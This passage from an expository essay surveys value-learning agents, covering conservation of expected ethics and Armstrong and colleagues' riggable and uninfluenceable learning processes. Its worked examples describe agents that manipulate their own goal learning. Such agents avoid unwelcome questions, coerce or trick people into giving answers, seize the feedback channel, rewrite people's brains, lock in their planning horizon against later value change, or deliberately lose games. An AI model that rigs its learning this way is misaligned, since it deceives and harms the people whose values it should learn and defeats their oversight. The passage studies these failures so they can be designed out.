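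Bostrom's agent adapts Dewey's. It assigns probabilities to possible worlds and, within each world, to the candidate utility functions. A function is correct in a given world if it meets a "value criterion", such as being the one described in the envelope. Petersen regards this criterion as the agent's real final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. He then asks whether an agent can learn a final goal at all. Learning means correcting something against a standard, as when a chess program learns to value its queen by finding that keeping it usually helps to win. If an agent corrects its supposed final goal against some further standard, then that standard was already its final goal.

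Petersen accepts the argument but thinks something worth calling value learning is still possible. Dickens's Scrooge begins by hoarding money and ends by spreading good cheer. We could say that Scrooge's final goal changed, or that he always wanted to be happy and was badly mistaken about what that involved. In the second description, the goal is fixed but so vague that making it more specific is a real discovery. Petersen admits that giving a potentially superintelligent machine a deliberately vague goal sounds unwise, but thinks a precise one must be worse, because human values are too complicated to write down exactly.

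A separate question is whether a perfectly stable goal is the right ideal. London and Mohseni (2025) argue that the best arguments for maximizing expected utility depend on the assumption that an agent's values are stable. In their models, agents that refine their preferences systematically do better than naïve expected utility maximizers, individually and together. Dewey's agent is less naïve than those maximizers because it plans for changes in its own beliefs about value, but it can make only the refinements that its evidence rule already allows.

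The envelope picture also assumes that the paper was sealed before the AI started, so nothing the AI does can change what is written on it. Equation (3) does not assume this. Armstrong and colleagues compare an agent that must maximize the reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago with one that must maximize the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The second agent can write that reward itself. Designers can express either instruction as an evidence rule P₂(U | history), and the agent will follow equation (3) in both cases, so their choice of rule determines whether it discovers a goal or makes one up.

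### What the designers have to supply

Equation (3) requires the designers to choose a pool of utility functions, the prior probability of each, and the rule for updating on evidence. P₂ covers both the prior and the update rule, since the prior is the probability P₂ gives before anything has happened. Everitt and Hutter separate the two in their version, which has an explicit prior C(u) over a class of utility functions and uses rewards as the evidence.

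If the pool of candidate utility functions doesn't contain the right one, the agent can never find it, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero. One participant in the *Superintelligence 21* discussion asked why we should expect to be able to produce a pool that includes an adequate function. Designers could use a very large pool, but the agent would then depend more on its prior and evidence rule to pick out the right function. Sotala identifies a more basic obstacle in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*. There is no satisfactory definition of human values, so designers don't know what kind of thing the pool should contain.

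The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. Armstrong's undecided agent causes three deaths instead of baking one cake because three is more than one. If its designers had counted cake in slices, eight to a cake, it would have baked the cake, although the choice of unit has no bearing on which function is correct. Evidence about which function is correct doesn't settle how many cakes are worth a death. Soares compares this kind of problem to combining the preferences of voters and reports that researchers had begun to study toy models of it.

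Soares accepts that we can't write down a good goal directly. A system whose goal is to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on, because nothing in that goal counts against kidnapping. Hibbard once suggested training a recognizer for signs of human happiness and building an AI to produce as many of those signs as possible, though he later acknowledged that the proposal was flawed. The AI would do best by manufacturing animatronic figures that display those signs. If the designers ruled these out, it might drug people instead, and if they ruled out drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains. Soares argues that each patch rules out one strategy but leaves the system maximizing the same quantity.

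Programs can learn to recognize cats from examples, though nobody can write a definition of a cat. This makes learning from examples look more promising for values too, but Soares finds that the difficulties return in the three things the designers must supply.

The first difficulty is that the candidate utility functions have to be written in some vocabulary. Suppose programmers want a system to make diamond. They label their examples by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they provide a tool that finds atoms in the system's model of the world. The system then discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled "atom". It now finds no diamond in any future it considers likely, so it is indifferent between those futures. Its choices depend entirely on the tiny remaining probability that the world contains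 fundamental carbon atoms after all. Hibbard's unspecified matching algorithm would have to solve this problem each time the model changed.

The examples may also support the wrong candidate. Soares retells an old story about a program trained to distinguish photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It did very well on the pictures held back for testing but badly on new ones. Its makers had photographed the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to recognize brightness. Similarly, examples that rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly fit "human-shaped things that proclaim happiness" as well as they fit happiness. The designers could rule out that reading by adding a few examples of animatronics that proclaim happiness, rated poorly, but only if they thought of it.

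A cautious system could ask its operators about features that the examples leave open, but there are a great many of these, and it may not know which ones people care about. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and asks whether the happy people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest.

The next step would be to have the system model its operators and infer their preferences from that model. The evidence rule then has to distinguish what people want from what they would be pleased to see. In Soares's example, an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. If the system reports in both cases that the friend is safe, and the operator believes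 it, the operator may prefer the second sequence of observations, though almost nobody would prefer it if they knew what had happened.

Readers of *Superintelligence 21* argued about a simpler case, in which an AI's owner calls some of its actions "friendly". According to the guide, a reinforcement learner would try to hear the word as often as possible, whereas a value learner would treat it as evidence about something hidden. The value learner would gain nothing by tricking the owner into saying it more, because the word would then be weaker evidence. One reader objected that the owner's shout of "Friendly!" is what puts an example into the training data, so "make the owner shout" fits that data perfectly. Another replied that the shout makes something a training example without making it an instance of what the owner means. The guide's AI and the objector's AI both fit equation (3), but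 they use different evidence rules. The first gives less weight to a word obtained by trickery, and the second simply counts shouts. The designers have to write the first kind of rule, so they must specify what counts as trickery, much as they had to specify what counts as covering a camera for the fixed-goal robot.

*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, an online post, says that value learning runs into the original problem again, because designers can't specify a perfect way of learning a goal any more than they could specify a perfect goal. It proposes that the system should learn at every level, including how to learn its values and how to interpret people's feedback.

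Adding one more level to equation (3) doesn't achieve this. If the agent is uncertain which of several evidence rules is correct, the designers must give it a rule for weighing them, and averaging over the evidence rules again produces a single fixed function of the history. The extra level might still be useful, because the phone rule could then lose weight if it proved unreliable. To leave no level fixed, the system would have to use its hypotheses to evaluate one another and themselves, so its confidence in a hypothesis could depend on its existing confidence in that same hypothesis. The post's author says in a comment that it "seems quite unclear" how this should work.

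### Planning only a few steps ahead

Even if every term in equation (3) were specified, no machine could evaluate it exactly. Bostrom calls his own version wildly intractable. A real agent would have to approximate it, and the obvious way is to look only N steps ahead.

*Value learners & wireheading* argues that this brings back the resistance to change that equation (3) was supposed to remove. Suppose the delivery robot plans three days ahead, so on Monday it counts deliveries up to the end of Wednesday. It predicts that on Wednesday it will be planning for Friday, and will spend the afternoon asking customers what they want so that it can serve them better on Thursday and Friday. This survey would reduce Wednesday's deliveries, and its benefits would come too late to be included in Monday's count. The robot would therefore do better on that count if it rewrote itself to keep the end of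 Wednesday as its horizon. It would then plan two days ahead on Tuesday and one day ahead on Wednesday, and would never carry out the survey.

A comment under the post gives a human example. Someone who cares only about the next three years takes out a loan due just after that and plans to spend it all on pleasure. Two years later, they will still care about the next three years, which now include the due date, so they will worry about the debt. By today's standard, their best plan includes some way to stop their future self from worrying.

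The post calls approximations with this property "sticky", since an agent using one regards any later change to it as a corruption of its values. The problem can arise even if the agent can't rewrite its program. For example, a Go program might look a moderate number of moves ahead and estimate the value of the resulting position. If it could predict its own later choices, it could make a worse move now to remove options it expects its future self to misjudge.

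An agent that considers only its next action has no later choices to guard against, but it can't plan, so all its intelligence has to be in how it scores immediate actions. The post also considers an agent that picks out a few important consequences of each action and reasons from those instead of searching through futures, but reports difficulty in showing that such an agent would behave well.

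## Would it avoid questions whose answers it dislikes?

A value learner asks questions because it scores each future by the beliefs about value it would hold at the end. This scoring also seems to give it a reason to steer towards futures in which it ends up believing in a utility function that is easy to satisfy. Dewey argued in a footnote that the agent cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of any utility function through its actions, as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability.

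### What Bayes' rule guarantees

The footnote relies on a few lines of algebra. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or not-o, and h is some hypothesis. Its probability for h will then become P(h | o) or P(h | not-o). If we weight each of these by its chance of coming about, we get the probability the agent expects to end up with:

P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o) = P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

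So the probability the agent expects to have after seeing the evidence equals the probability it has now. Armstrong calls this conservation of expected evidence, a name taken from a blog post. For example, the delivery robot at the bridge had an even chance of seeing a lorry. Seeing one would raise its probability that the bridge was open from 0.5 to 0.8, and seeing none would lower it to 0.2, so the average was still 0.5. The robot could expect to change its mind, but not in a particular direction. In Everitt and Hutter's comparison, you can learn that there is milk in a fridge by seeing it there, but not by deciding to look.

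This result is closely related to the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, someone who is certain that they will believe a claim to degree r tomorrow should believe it to degree r today. Briggs (2009) discusses several counterexamples in *Distorted Reflection*. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ knows what they will believe, but this gives them no reason to believe it now. Briggs proves that, under some idealizing assumptions, the principle holds for people who are certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and that the evidence they update on will be true. For anyone else, today's belief should differ from the predicted belief by the amount they expect the predicted belief to depart from a proper update.

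The designers of a value learner write its evidence rule, P₂, and equation (3) doesn't require P₂ to be a proper update. They could accidentally build in something like LSQ.

### What the footnote leaves out

Suppose the delivery robot has two buttons, labelled "fast" and "unbroken", and its designers write the rule that its goal is whatever the last button pressed is labelled. The robot can reach both buttons, so:

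P₂("fast" | the robot pressed "fast") = 1
P₂("fast" | the robot pressed "unbroken") = 0

For every history, the probabilities of the two goals lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, as the axioms require. But the robot can choose which goal gets all the probability.

The algebra still holds for each plan taken separately. If the robot is certain that it will press "fast", it already gives "fast" a probability of 1, and pressing the button doesn't change that. But the algebra doesn't compare plans, and Dewey's footnote is true only if the probability that a utility function is correct is also the same whichever plan the agent follows. *Conservation of expected moral evidence clarified*, an online post by Armstrong, illustrates the difference with pulsars, a kind of star. Nothing we do can shift our expectation of how many pulsars the galaxy contained last year, but a being with the power to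 build pulsars could easily shift its expectation for next year. Under the button rule, the robot can likewise shift its expectation of which goal is right by choosing which button to press.

P₁ and P₂ must also come from one joint distribution, so the agent must interpret an answer using the same model it used to predict it. Suppose the robot gives "fast" and "unbroken" equal probability, and P₁ correctly predicts that nine in ten customers with unopened parcels will answer "fast". If P₂ gives probability 1 to whatever the customer answers, asking one of these customers raises the expected probability of "fast" from 0.5 to 0.9.

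If P₂ uses all the information in P₁, it takes into account that these customers answer "fast" with probability 0.95 if speed is what matters and 0.85 if it isn't. The answer "fast" then raises the probability that speed matters from 0.5 to only 0.475 / 0.9, or about 0.53, and "unbroken" lowers it to 0.025 / 0.1 = 0.25. Weighted by the chance of each answer, these average 0.5, so the robot gains nothing by choosing customers who haven't looked inside the box.

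Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this for an agent that learns from rewards. It predicts the reward r that it will observe in state s with a distribution B, and interprets that reward with a distribution C over utility functions u. They assume that u doesn't depend on the state, which takes care of independence. If B and C also give every reward the same probability, the two cancel:

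Σ B(r | s) × C(u) × C(r | s, u) / C(r | s) = Σ C(u) × C(r | s, u) = C(u)

The sums run over all possible rewards. If the agent has rigged its sensor to show 1 whatever happens, that reward has probability 1 under B but is still uncertain under C. B and C then no longer cancel, and the agent can predict which way its beliefs will move.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that designers would normally satisfy these requirements without special effort. He described the usual Bayesian approach in the discussion under *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (Armstrong, 2016), a post about agents that infer people's goals from their behaviour. In this approach, a person's values are hidden facts, settled before the agent first acts, and what the person says is evidence about them. Christiano could not construct such an agent that manipulates people, even if the agent's model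 was badly mistaken.

Jessica Taylor gave an example in the same discussion. An agent assigns a 40 per cent probability to someone liking heroin. It also assumes that the person reports their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not they have had any. If heroin is worth 5 to a person who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't, giving it to them has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The agent would learn just as much without giving it, so it doesn't. Because its model overlooks heroin's effect on what people say, the agent has no incentive to use heroin to change their answers.

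Armstrong answered that this structure is hard to get and that most proposals for value learning lack it. For instance, if a designer assumes that people are perfectly rational, an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to report perfect happiness will conclude that they enjoy being threatened. Christiano did allow that manipulation could appear if people's values depended on the agent's actions, or if designers specified directly how the agent should update on its observations. He didn't expect anyone to do either, but equation (3) requires such a specification.

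### Cake or Death

Armstrong's "Cake or Death" problem, named after an Eddie Izzard sketch, shows how an agent might exploit a faulty evidence rule. The agent again chooses between one cake and three deaths, with equal weight on each utility function. It uses the sound formula, so it avoids the naïve error shown with the drone. But this time it has worked out from earlier observations that if it asks which function is correct, the answer will be "cake".

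If it asks, all the weight goes to the cake function, and it bakes one cake. If it doesn't ask, both functions keep a weight of one half, and its best option is to cause three deaths:

Asking: 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1
Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

So it doesn't ask, and it causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking would still be worth 1.5, so it would give up anything worth less than 1.5 to get someone to say "cake". Armstrong notes that what it gives up could include things that matter a great deal to people.

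The agent knows what the answer would be, but its evidence rule takes the answer into account only when the agent hears it. Armstrong first described the problem in the post *Cake, or death!*, where he attributed it to a "badly designed" rule. People sometimes behave similarly. Armstrong compares the agent's ignorance to plausible deniability, and one of his readers described a manager who pays staff by their sales and would forbid unscrupulous methods if anyone asked, but is careful not to ask how they made the sales.

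An agent that cannot avoid a question may still be able to influence the answer. Armstrong suggests that it could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or word the question ambiguously. It could also exploit people's different responses to similar cases. For example, many people who would divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several would not push someone in front of it to stop it. An agent that must generalize from a few examples could present whichever case supports the principle it prefers. At the extreme, it could threaten people or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

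I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ordinary expected utility maximizer never gains by turning down free information. The delivery robot, for example, takes the ring road, worth 7, if it doesn't watch for a lorry. If it watches first, it has an even chance of seeing one and taking the bridge, worth 8.4. Otherwise it takes the ring road, so watching is worth 7.7 on average. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that Good's proof assumes learning changes the agent's probabilities but not its options or utility function.

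The Cake or Death agent breaks this assumption because hearing the answer changes which utility function it then maximizes. We can also describe the agent with a single combined function Ū, which assigns 1 to "heard 'cake', baked a cake" and 1.5 to "heard nothing, caused three deaths". The agent is then an ordinary maximizer, but hearing the answer can itself lower its utility, so Good's theorem doesn't apply.

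One reader of *Cake, or death!* pointed out that the problem seems to disappear if a possible world also specifies what would happen under each strategy the agent might follow. An agent that knew the programmer would answer "cake" would then know it was in a cake world, whether or not it asked. In Armstrong's version, a world contains only what actually happens, so not asking puts the agent in a third world where the question remains open. Under the reader's proposal, the answer is a fact that the agent can discover but can't avoid by not asking. The proposal doesn't settle which answer should count if the programmer would say "cake" to one wording of the question and "death" to another.

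### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy is to make the agent's beliefs about value obey the same law as its beliefs about facts. For every utility function U and every action a,

E[P(U) after a] = P(U)

where E is the agent's expectation before it acts. He calls this conservation of expected ethics. In *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, he notes that doing nothing is also an action, so it is more accurate to require the same expectation after any two actions.

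The Cake or Death agent fails this test, because it expects the cake function to have a weight of 1 if it asks and 0.5 if it doesn't. If its rule passed the test, the agent would already give the cake function its full weight, because it knows it would hear "cake". Causing three deaths would then be worth 0, and the agent would bake the cake without asking. It could still learn from answers it couldn't predict. If "cake" and "death" were equally likely, asking would move the weight of the cake function to 1 or 0, averaging 0.5.

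Philosophers had already considered a similar idea. Ryan Carey noted in an online comment that conservation of expected ethics is roughly a weak form of a principle called Desire Reflection. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) defends Desire Reflection by arguing that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Arntzenius uses the principle to judge theories of rational choice, whereas Armstrong wants designers to build it into an agent.

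Designers have to build this condition in because an agent can violate it while still maximizing expected utility. In Armstrong's standard example, a child expects that any parent would forbid taking a cookie, and so takes one without asking. If the child values leaving the cookie at 0, taking it without having heard a ban at 1, and taking it after hearing one at −1, then taking it without asking is the best choice. Armstrong says this violates our idea that values shouldn't depend on accidents such as whether the child asked, because "taking cookies is wrong only if I ask" is no better than "taking cookies is wrong only if the galaxy has an even number of pulsars".

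Some readers objected that the child may expect a lighter punishment, or that ignoring a direct order may be a further wrong. Armstrong agreed that the example isn't perfect. The child's three numbers are consistent with either explanation, so we can't use them to determine whether the child is avoiding evidence about what is right or cares about not defying an order.

### Facts mixed with values

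The simple condition works for statements about values alone, but Armstrong found that it fails for statements that combine values and facts. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of another. One is cake and the other is death, and the agent doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it has to act. It gives each utility function a weight of one half, so it plans to make three of the easy thing, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source then tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will instead make one of the hard thing, which is worth only 1.

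| What the agent hears | Weight on cake if cake is easy | Weight on cake if death is easy | Average weight on cake | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| The moral value is the hard one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The moral value is the easy one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 |

The average weight on cake is the same in every row, so the simple condition is satisfied. But the agent will avoid a source it expects to call the hard thing moral, and will go to great lengths to consult one it expects to call the easy thing moral.

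*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a useful test for such designs, which is whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains. In this example it would. If the agent asks people honestly and both answers are equally likely, it will make either three or one of whichever thing they favour, for an average of two. If it finds out which thing is easy to make and then makes people favour that one, it gets three. This plan still satisfies the simple condition, because before the agent knows which thing is easy, it expects a weight of 0.5 on cake.

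Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition so that it must hold given any fact h:

E[P(U | h) after a] = P(U | h)

Suppose h is "death is easy". The agent knows that if it listens to the source, the death function will have a weight of 0 when h is true. The stronger condition requires that weight to be 0 when h is true even if the agent doesn't listen. The same holds for cake when cake is easy, so the agent will make one of whichever is hard whether or not it listens, and it loses nothing by listening. Armstrong knew of no earlier version of the stronger condition.

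The stronger condition also rules out some worse plans. *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* (Armstrong, 2016) lists actions that satisfy the simple condition, and credits Jessica Taylor with help on the list. An agent unsure of people's values could ask them casually or emphatically. It could also build a robot that rewires people to answer at random, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite. All of these leave an expected weight of 0.5 on each side. The rewiring plans fail the stronger condition if h is "they would have answered 'cake'". Given h, asking takes the weight on cake to 1, while random rewiring leaves an expected weight of 0.5 and rewiring people to give the opposite answer takes it to 0.

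### Armstrong's doubts

Armstrong wasn't sure anyone could build an agent that met the stronger condition, and wondered whether it was too strong to be useful. He suggested designers might have to restrict the facts the condition covers. A customer complaint shows why. Suppose customers who mind breakages complain after 80 per cent of fast deliveries and 20 per cent of slow ones, while customers who want speed do the reverse. If both kinds are equally likely, a complaint after a fast delivery should raise the probability of "unbroken" to 0.8, and a complaint after a slow one should lower it to 0.2. The robot is learning correctly and manipulating nobody, yet it violates the stronger condition because the probability of "unbroken" given a complaint depends on how it drove.

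An earlier form of the condition, in *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*, avoids this problem by covering only events independent of the agent's actions. Armstrong felt that this was enough, but admitted that he had felt the same about the simple condition. The earlier form also requires the designers to know which events the agent cannot affect, and a very capable agent may be able to affect more than they expect.

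Armstrong also had no general method for constructing the probabilities. One idea was to start with rough estimates for the facts and the utility functions and adjust them until the equations hold, but he couldn't tell whether this would always work or whether a few extreme values would distort the result. Even with perfect probabilities, a real machine may update incorrectly. Neth notes that exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, and that an agent that assigns any nonzero probability to updating wrongly will face some situations in which maximizing expected utility means refusing free information.

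An agent that met the stronger condition would still have no special interest in finding out what people value. It would ask only when the answer might improve its decisions, and if it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care what its values were. Designers may want a young agent to be more eager to learn. Armstrong warns that an agent given an added desire to learn about values might avoid someone likely to contradict what it had already heard. With no working example of an agent that satisfies the condition, he turned to a different design, which gives up probabilities over utility functions and makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values.

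## When is the agent learning its values, and when is it choosing them?

The delivery robot with two buttons could choose its own goal even though it obeyed the axioms of probability. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 paper by Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, compares such an agent to someone who will go to a tossed coin in an hour and can either look at it or turn it to heads. Only looking counts as learning, although the same prior and update describe both cases.

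Armstrong and colleagues wanted conditions that separate learning values from choosing them. They begin with a very general version of Dewey's evidence rule. The agent takes a fixed number of steps, and for each complete history h the rule assigns a probability, P(R | h), to every candidate reward function R, which, as before, scores complete histories. Any rule of this form counts as a learning process, even one that makes the agent's goal whatever the agent has written on the ground.

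### A child asks a parent

The running example is a child who doesn't know whether to become a banker or a doctor and can ask either the mother or the father. If the answer is "banker", the child assigns probability 1 to the banker function, and if it is "doctor", the child assigns probability 1 to the doctor function. Banking is the easier goal, so the child scores 10 if it ends up with the banker function and 1 with the doctor function.

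This rule stays the same throughout, and only the child's belief about how the parents would answer varies. An environment, written μ, specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. Here it specifies both parents' answers, and there are four possible environments.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | The learning process is |
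|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if we can write it as

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where the sum runs over the environments. P(μ | h) is the agent's belief about which environment it is in, given its history. P(R | μ) gives the probability that R is the right function in environment μ, and it doesn't depend on anything the agent does. An earlier post, *Uninfluenceable agents*, starts from a similar idea, that the agent is uncertain about its reward function only because it is uncertain about the initial state of the world.

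If the parents are bound to agree, P(R | μ) is easy to specify. The banker reward function is correct in the environment where both would say "banker", and the doctor reward function is correct in the one where both would say "doctor". The child can learn which environment it is in by asking either parent.

If all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely, there is no way to fill it in. Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The rule makes the banker function certain without the father's answer, so that function must be right whatever he would have said. By the same reasoning, if the child asks the father and hears "doctor", the doctor function must be right whatever the mother would have said. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", both functions would then have to be right with probability 1. The reader of *Cake,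 or death!* left open this case, where the answer depends on how the agent asks.

The child still can't push the result in a particular direction, because either parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor". To express this, Armstrong and colleagues take each complete history and average the candidate functions, weighted by their probabilities:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h) × R

The average is itself a reward function, such as one that is half banker and half doctor. A process is unriggable if the expected average,

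Σ P(h | g, π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, starting from any history g that the agent might have reached so far. Otherwise, the process is riggable. This is the simple form of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, applied to the average reward function and required at every step.

A child who knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor" fails this test. The parent it asks determines which function it ends up with, so it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask. It asks its mother because the banker function lets it score 10 rather than 1.

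More generally, the child's process is unriggable if the two ways the parents could disagree are equally likely, and uninfluenceable only if the parents cannot disagree.

A process can meet these conditions and still teach the agent the wrong thing, because they concern how the agent learns. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. If the AI immediately asks one of them at random and takes the answer as its goal, it is learning properly, even if it happens to ask the liar. If it first works out which guard is truthful, the process becomes riggable, even though this approach sounds more careful. An AI that expects an inconvenient answer from the truthful guard can then leave without asking, or coerce the guard into giving a different answer.

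A small change in what an agent can do may also move it from one class to another. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that gives people access when they type the right password. If the bot can only ask users for the password, its learning process remains uninfluenceable. If it can also tell them the password, its best plan is to tell everyone and then let them all in.

### Why a fixed average is not enough

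Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what an unriggable process can still allow. A coin toss decides which side the agent plays. On heads, it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black and has the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays.

The agent has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it swaps, because swapping just makes tails lead to that reward function instead of heads. The expected reward function is therefore the same either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that has swapped gets its reward when its own side loses. If it is evenly matched with its opponent and there are no draws, the agent will swap, because honest play has an expected reward of 0.5, while swapping and then losing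 on purpose has an expected reward of 1.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey explained the difference between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes by comparing it to measuring the effect of a treatment. The agent's action has no effect on the reward function in any individual case if the process is uninfluenceable, and no effect on average if it is unriggable. A drug that helped half its patients and harmed the other half equally would also have no average effect. Similarly, the swap reverses the agent's goal after every toss, but the reversals cancel out on average.

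*Rigged reward learning* gives a more ordinary example. A household robot has a switch that sets its goal to cooking or tidying, and its owner will be home in an hour to set it. The robot thinks the two choices are equally likely. If it sets the switch at random now, it gains an hour of work. This favours neither job on average, but half the time the robot will be doing the job its owner didn't want.

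This kind of balance is also fragile. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a case where the child, now a robot, finds one parent's diary before asking anyone. Suppose all four combinations were equally likely beforehand, and the mother's diary raises the chance that she would say "banker" to 0.8 but reveals nothing about the father. Asking her is now worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 5.5 for asking him, so the robot has a reason to choose her. Strictly speaking, a process is not unriggable if the agent can come across such a diary, because the expected average must be independent of the policy after every possible history. A process can therefore be unriggable without being uninfluenceable only if the agent never learns anything that upsets the balance. If the parents had agreed on an answer beforehand, either diary would tell the robot what both of them would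 say, and it would still make no difference whom it asked.

### How far the two conditions coincide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, put the formula for an uninfluenceable process into the expected average. The probability of ending up with R, as the agent sees it at history g, becomes

Σ P(μ | g) × P(R | μ)

and the policy has dropped out. What remains is the agent's present belief about its environment, combined with a fixed judgement about which function is right in each. Conservation of expected evidence holds for that belief, so it holds for the agent's belief about the reward function too.

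Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, provided we can enlarge the set of environments. The new set predicts the same observations, and an agent has the same best policies under either process.

The child with four equally likely combinations shows how the proof works. Before asking, its average function is half banker and half doctor, or ½B + ½D. Hearing "banker" from either parent changes this to B, a shift of ½B − ½D, and hearing "doctor" produces the opposite shift. Now assign each environment the starting average plus the shifts that *both* parents' answers would cause:

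- if both would say "banker", 1.5B − 0.5D
- if both would say "doctor", 1.5D − 0.5B
- if they would disagree, 0.5B + 0.5D

If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the father would have been equally likely to give either answer. The child therefore averages 1.5B − 0.5D with 0.5B + 0.5D and gets B, as the original rule requires. The same calculation works for the other three histories. In general, the shift from a question the agent didn't ask averages to zero because the process is unriggable. An environment contains enough detail for such an assignment because it specifies responses to every possible series of actions, whereas a history records only one.

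The new process gives the same averages but changes what the child is learning about. None of the four environments now has plain "banker" or plain "doctor" as its right goal. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive version, in which a ghost has already decided on the robot's career and possesses whichever parent the robot asks. The robot would see "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as before, but it would now be discovering a decision made before it asked.

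Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses whose answer will count, and then it sees both. If the answers differ, the child knows which environment it is in, but its goal still depends on whom it chose. To make this process uninfluenceable, Armstrong and colleagues add twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. If all sixteen environments are equally likely, the child should expect the same observations as it would with the original four.

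The same device works for the chess player. We can suppose that a hidden fact has settled which side the agent should want to win, and that the coin always lands so as to fit both this fact and the agent's decision about swapping. The agent would still see heads half the time whatever it did. Its learning would be uninfluenceable because it couldn't influence the hidden fact, yet it would still swap, which would put it on the side it wants beaten, and then lose on purpose. Whether we call the agent a learner or a manipulator therefore depends on whether we accept its picture of the world, and an absurd picture can make manipulation formally count as learning.

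### Giving up reward for certain

Riggable processes permit something worse. Suppose again that the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", but that asking the mother now costs one point under both functions:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Score by the doctor function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. But the child judges each option by the function it would end up with after choosing it, so it scores asking the mother at 9 and asking the father at 1, and it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because another policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the agent might learn.

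An unriggable agent never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every candidate function. Suppose policy A is certain to beat policy B by every candidate function. For each function, we can choose a threshold below any score A might get and above any score B might get. The agent's expected score is then above the average threshold under A and below it under B. Because the process is unriggable, this average is the same for both policies. A therefore has the higher expected score, and the agent won't choose B. In the child's case, the thresholds could be 9.5 for the banker function and 0.5 for the doctor function. The argument fails there because the average depends on the policy: asking the mother puts all the weight on 9.5, while asking the father puts it all on 0.5.

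The guarantee covers only policies that lose with certainty, and it shouldn't cover more. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, which uses "biased" for what Armstrong and colleagues later called riggable, points out that a good learner may choose a policy that is worse on average by every function. Suppose the delivery robot can either do nothing, which scores 0, or ask whether customers want "fast" or "unbroken" and then specialize. Specializing scores 1 by the goal the customers chose and −2 by the other. If the goals are equally likely, the expected score for asking, measured by "fast" alone, is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, which is worse than doing nothing. The same is true for "unbroken". But the robot always specializes in the goal the customers chose, so asking is worth 1, and it should ask.

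A riggable process doesn't always lead the agent to sacrifice reward. Without the one-point penalty, the child gives up nothing by asking the mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the candidate functions with others, preserving weighted averages, without changing how the evidence selects among them.

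The proof constructs such a relabelling. If the process is riggable, the agent must at some point have two actions, *a* and *b*, that lead to different average functions, R₁ and R₂ respectively. The proof relabels R₁ to score 1 after *a* and 2 after *b*, and R₂ to score −1 after *a* and 0 after *b*. Action *b* now scores one point higher than *a* under both functions. But choosing *a* leads to R₁ and a score of 1, while choosing *b* leads to R₂ and a score of 0, so the agent takes *a*. If designers know only that their process is riggable, they can't rule out a sacrifice without also examining the goals the process might select.

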